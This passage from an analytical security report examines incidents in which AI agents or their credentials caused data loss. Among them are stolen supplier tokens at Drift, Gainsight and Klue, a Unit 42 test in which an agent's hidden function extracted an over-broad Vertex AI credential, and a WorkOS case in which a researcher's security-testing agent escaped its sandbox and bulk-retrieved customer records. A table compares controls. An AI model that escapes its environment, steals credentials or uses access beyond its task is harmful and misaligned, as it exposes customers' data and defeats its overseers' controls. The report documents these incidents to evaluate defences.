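SpyCloud, another security company, lost customer records through Drift although it was no longer a Drift customer. Trend Micro infers that nobody deactivated the token when the contract ended. Of these cases, this is the clearest argument for periodic reviews. A reviewer would have needed to know only that SpyCloud had stopped using Drift, without understanding the token's permissions. SpyCloud doesn't specify when the contract ended, so it's unclear whether a quarterly review would have come in time. Revoking the token when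 the contract ended would have been quicker.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a similar theft since then, in which attackers stole and reused tokens from another software company, Gainsight, starting in late October 2025. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five security companies confirmed that they were affected in the same way by a breach at the business intelligence firm Klue. A company can run its own agents carefully and still lose data through a token that a supplier stores badly.

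### Broad default permissions on Vertex AI

An attacker can also steal a credential from a running agent. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in a test on their own account on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building agents, and described no victims. The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (March 2026) reported their findings.

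In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 describes deploying an agent with a hidden function that requested the agent's credential from the computer it ran on. The credential belonged to a default identity that Google had assigned to the agent. With that credential, the researchers could read all the data stored in the customer's cloud project, whatever the agent's job was, and download private software images belonging to Google.

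The credential's scopes potentially covered Gmail and Google Drive as well, but it couldn't open them because those services also required permissions that Google doesn't grant by default. Google confirmed that separate controls would have prevented the identity from altering its software images. These additional checks therefore limited what an overly broad credential could do.

The obvious remedy is to grant fewer permissions. Google now recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own account and grant it only what the agent needs. Short-lived credentials would help less, because the malicious function could request a new one each time it ran. A periodic review might have found the excess permissions, but only if it included accounts that Google manages. Reviewers could easily leave those out, assuming that Google looks after them.

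### An agent from outside

In October 2026, an agent that WorkOS had never registered got into one of the company's internal tools. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), included observations on AI-assisted attacks. After a security researcher came forward, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as that researcher's agent, which had escaped its test environment.

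Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) describes a researcher's test of ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that look for security weaknesses. The agent first reached the sales team's tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and closed it to the public internet.

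A review of WorkOS's own agents could not have included this agent. The relevant permissions belonged to the sales tool, which could query customer records and was reachable from outside. A review should have covered the tool's access, and limiting how many records it could fetch would have reduced the loss. The researcher needed a different control, a test environment that the agent couldn't leave.

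### How far the cases can be trusted

Published incidents are a selected sample. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures stayed private. Sudden, visible losses are most likely to make the news, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A slow fraud like the one the invoice agent might commit could go unnoticed for months, and the company might never announce it.

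A collection of failures also can't establish that excessive permissions cause incidents. Let $q$ be the share of incidents in which the agent had excessive permissions, and $s$ the share of all agents that have them. The incident rate for agents with excessive permissions, divided by the rate for other agents, is

$$\frac{q\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-q)}.$$

If 90% of incidents involve excessive permissions and half of all agents have them, those agents have incidents at nine times the rate of the others. If 90% of all agents have them, the two groups have incidents at the same rate, and the permissions make no measurable difference. Published cases give some idea of the share of incidents that involve excessive permissions, but none of the share of all agents that have them.

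Prevented harm is even harder to count. Okta and Anthropic have both described it, but both sell products that such accounts make look good. Most companies have no reason to announce that an agent tried to delete something and failed, and many wouldn't know it had happened.

Hindsight also makes controls look easier than they are. PocketOS could have avoided its loss by replacing one token, but beforehand it had no reason to single out that one. A company with 200 stored tokens would have to check them all, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. That may still be worth it, but the incident doesn't show how long the checks would take or how much legitimate work narrower tokens would have interrupted.

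The table gives a judgement of what each control would have done if it had been in place and worked as intended. "Approval" means that a person decides on the particular action, whether the request comes from the agent's software or the service.

| Case | Smaller permission set | Just-in-time grant | Separated duties | Approval | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's own mistakes** | | | | | |
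| SaaStr's database on Replit | Prevents, once live data is separate | Prevents, if the freeze stops all grants | Prevents, if someone else applies changes to live data | Probably prevents, since any deletion stands out in a freeze | Little effect |
| PocketOS's database on Railway | Prevents, if the token allows only domain changes | Prevents, because the token has expired | Reduces, if another party controls the backups | Uncertain, since the command shows only an ID | May prevent, if it covers stored tokens |
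| Anthropic: administrator role | Prevents, if the account can't grant it | Little effect | Prevents, if a second party confirms | Probably prevents, if the prompt shows the role's powers | Finds the role later |
| Anthropic: report on a public site | Prevents, if the agent can't publish there | Little effect | Prevents, if someone else publishes | Probably prevents, if the prompt shows that the site is public | Little effect |
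| Anthropic: 2,000 pods | Reduces, if the account reaches fewer pods | Reduces, if the grant names the pods | Prevents, if a second party confirms | Probably prevents, if the prompt shows the number | Little effect |
| **Stolen or extracted credentials** | | | | | |
| Drift token at Cloudflare | Reduces | Little effect if the thief has the refresh token | Little effect | Reduces, if Salesforce requires it for bulk exports | Little effect, unless it narrows the token |
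| Drift token at SpyCloud | Reduces | Prevents, if eligibility ends with the contract | Little effect | Reduces, as at Cloudflare | Prevents, if it comes in time |
| Vertex AI demonstration | Prevents most of the access | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | May reduce, if it covers Google's accounts |
| **Agent from outside** | | | | | |
| WorkOS's sales tool | Reduces | Uncertain | Little effect | Reduces, if bulk retrieval requires it | May prevent, if it covers internal tools |
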